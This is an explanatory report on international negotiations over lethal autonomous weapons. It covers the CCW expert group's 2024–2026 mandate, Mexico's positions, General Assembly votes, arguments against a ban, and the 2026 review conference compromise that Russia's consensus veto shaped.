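The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus, had a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts set out what an agreement might contain, but not decide whether it would be binding. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it during the talks.

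Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) was made on behalf of 39 parties, including Mexico, France, Germany and Pakistan, and three observer states also joined it. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), all 42 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text.

Mexico repeated the point in New York on 23 October, in one paragraph of the *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre armas convencionales* (2025), a statement mostly about small arms, landmines and cluster munitions. It said that the Dutch text offers a solid basis "to fulfill the mandate of concluding an instrument". This overstates the mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Mexico added that the outcome must be legally binding, a question the experts had no authority to settle.

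The First Committee approved resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2023, by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, and by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025. The United States and Russia both voted against the 2025 resolution, though the United States had supported the one in 2023.

Opponents of a ban make a serious legal argument that, because the law of war covers every weapon, a system that cannot be used lawfully is already illegal and one that can be used lawfully needs no ban. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that autonomy could even save civilian lives, for instance through more accurate targeting or munitions that disable themselves. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a software change that no inspector could see from the outside could, within hours, let a drone attack without the operator's approval it previously needed.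 States that kept to the treaty might then be at a disadvantage to those that cheated.

Mexico's four bans are vulnerable to the first of these arguments because they largely repeat existing law, but a rule on human control is not, because existing law has none. Verification is difficult, but that is true of much of the law of war, and states have still found it worth having rules they cannot fully police. The opponents also have an interest in the outcome, since Russia and the United States are among the leading developers of these weapons and want fewer restrictions, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

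### The 2026 sessions and the review conference

The expert group met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told the committee preparing the convention's review conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on the last day. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and had to decide what to do with the group's three years of work.

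Mexico had proposed opening negotiations, along with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted a binding treaty negotiated within one year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Most of the states present supported such a mandate. Russia blocked it, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which it could do alone because decisions required consensus.

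After an all-night session, the conference reached a compromise early on Saturday, 21 November. By 2028, the parties will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the instrument could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement", while campaigners said the mandate was watered down.

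The outcome was mostly a defeat for Mexico, which got neither the one-year deadline nor a commitment to binding rules. The Secretary-General's target of 2026, which Mexico had endorsed, has passed. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, since the parties are now supposed to work on an instrument and not just its elements. But Russia can still block the result in 2028, as it blocked the negotiations in 2026.

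Supporters of a treaty could avoid that veto by negotiating elsewhere. Mexico belonged to the core group behind the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions, which like-minded states negotiated outside the UN's consensus forums. The Arms Trade Treaty, on which Arrocha worked, went through the General Assembly. All three treaties took effect, but neither Russia nor the United States has ratified any of them. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could bind its supporters fairly soon but leave out the armies most likely to use the weapons. Some supporters might also withdraw later, as several countries have recently decided to do from the landmine and cluster munitions conventions. Mexico deplored this trend in its statement of October 2025.
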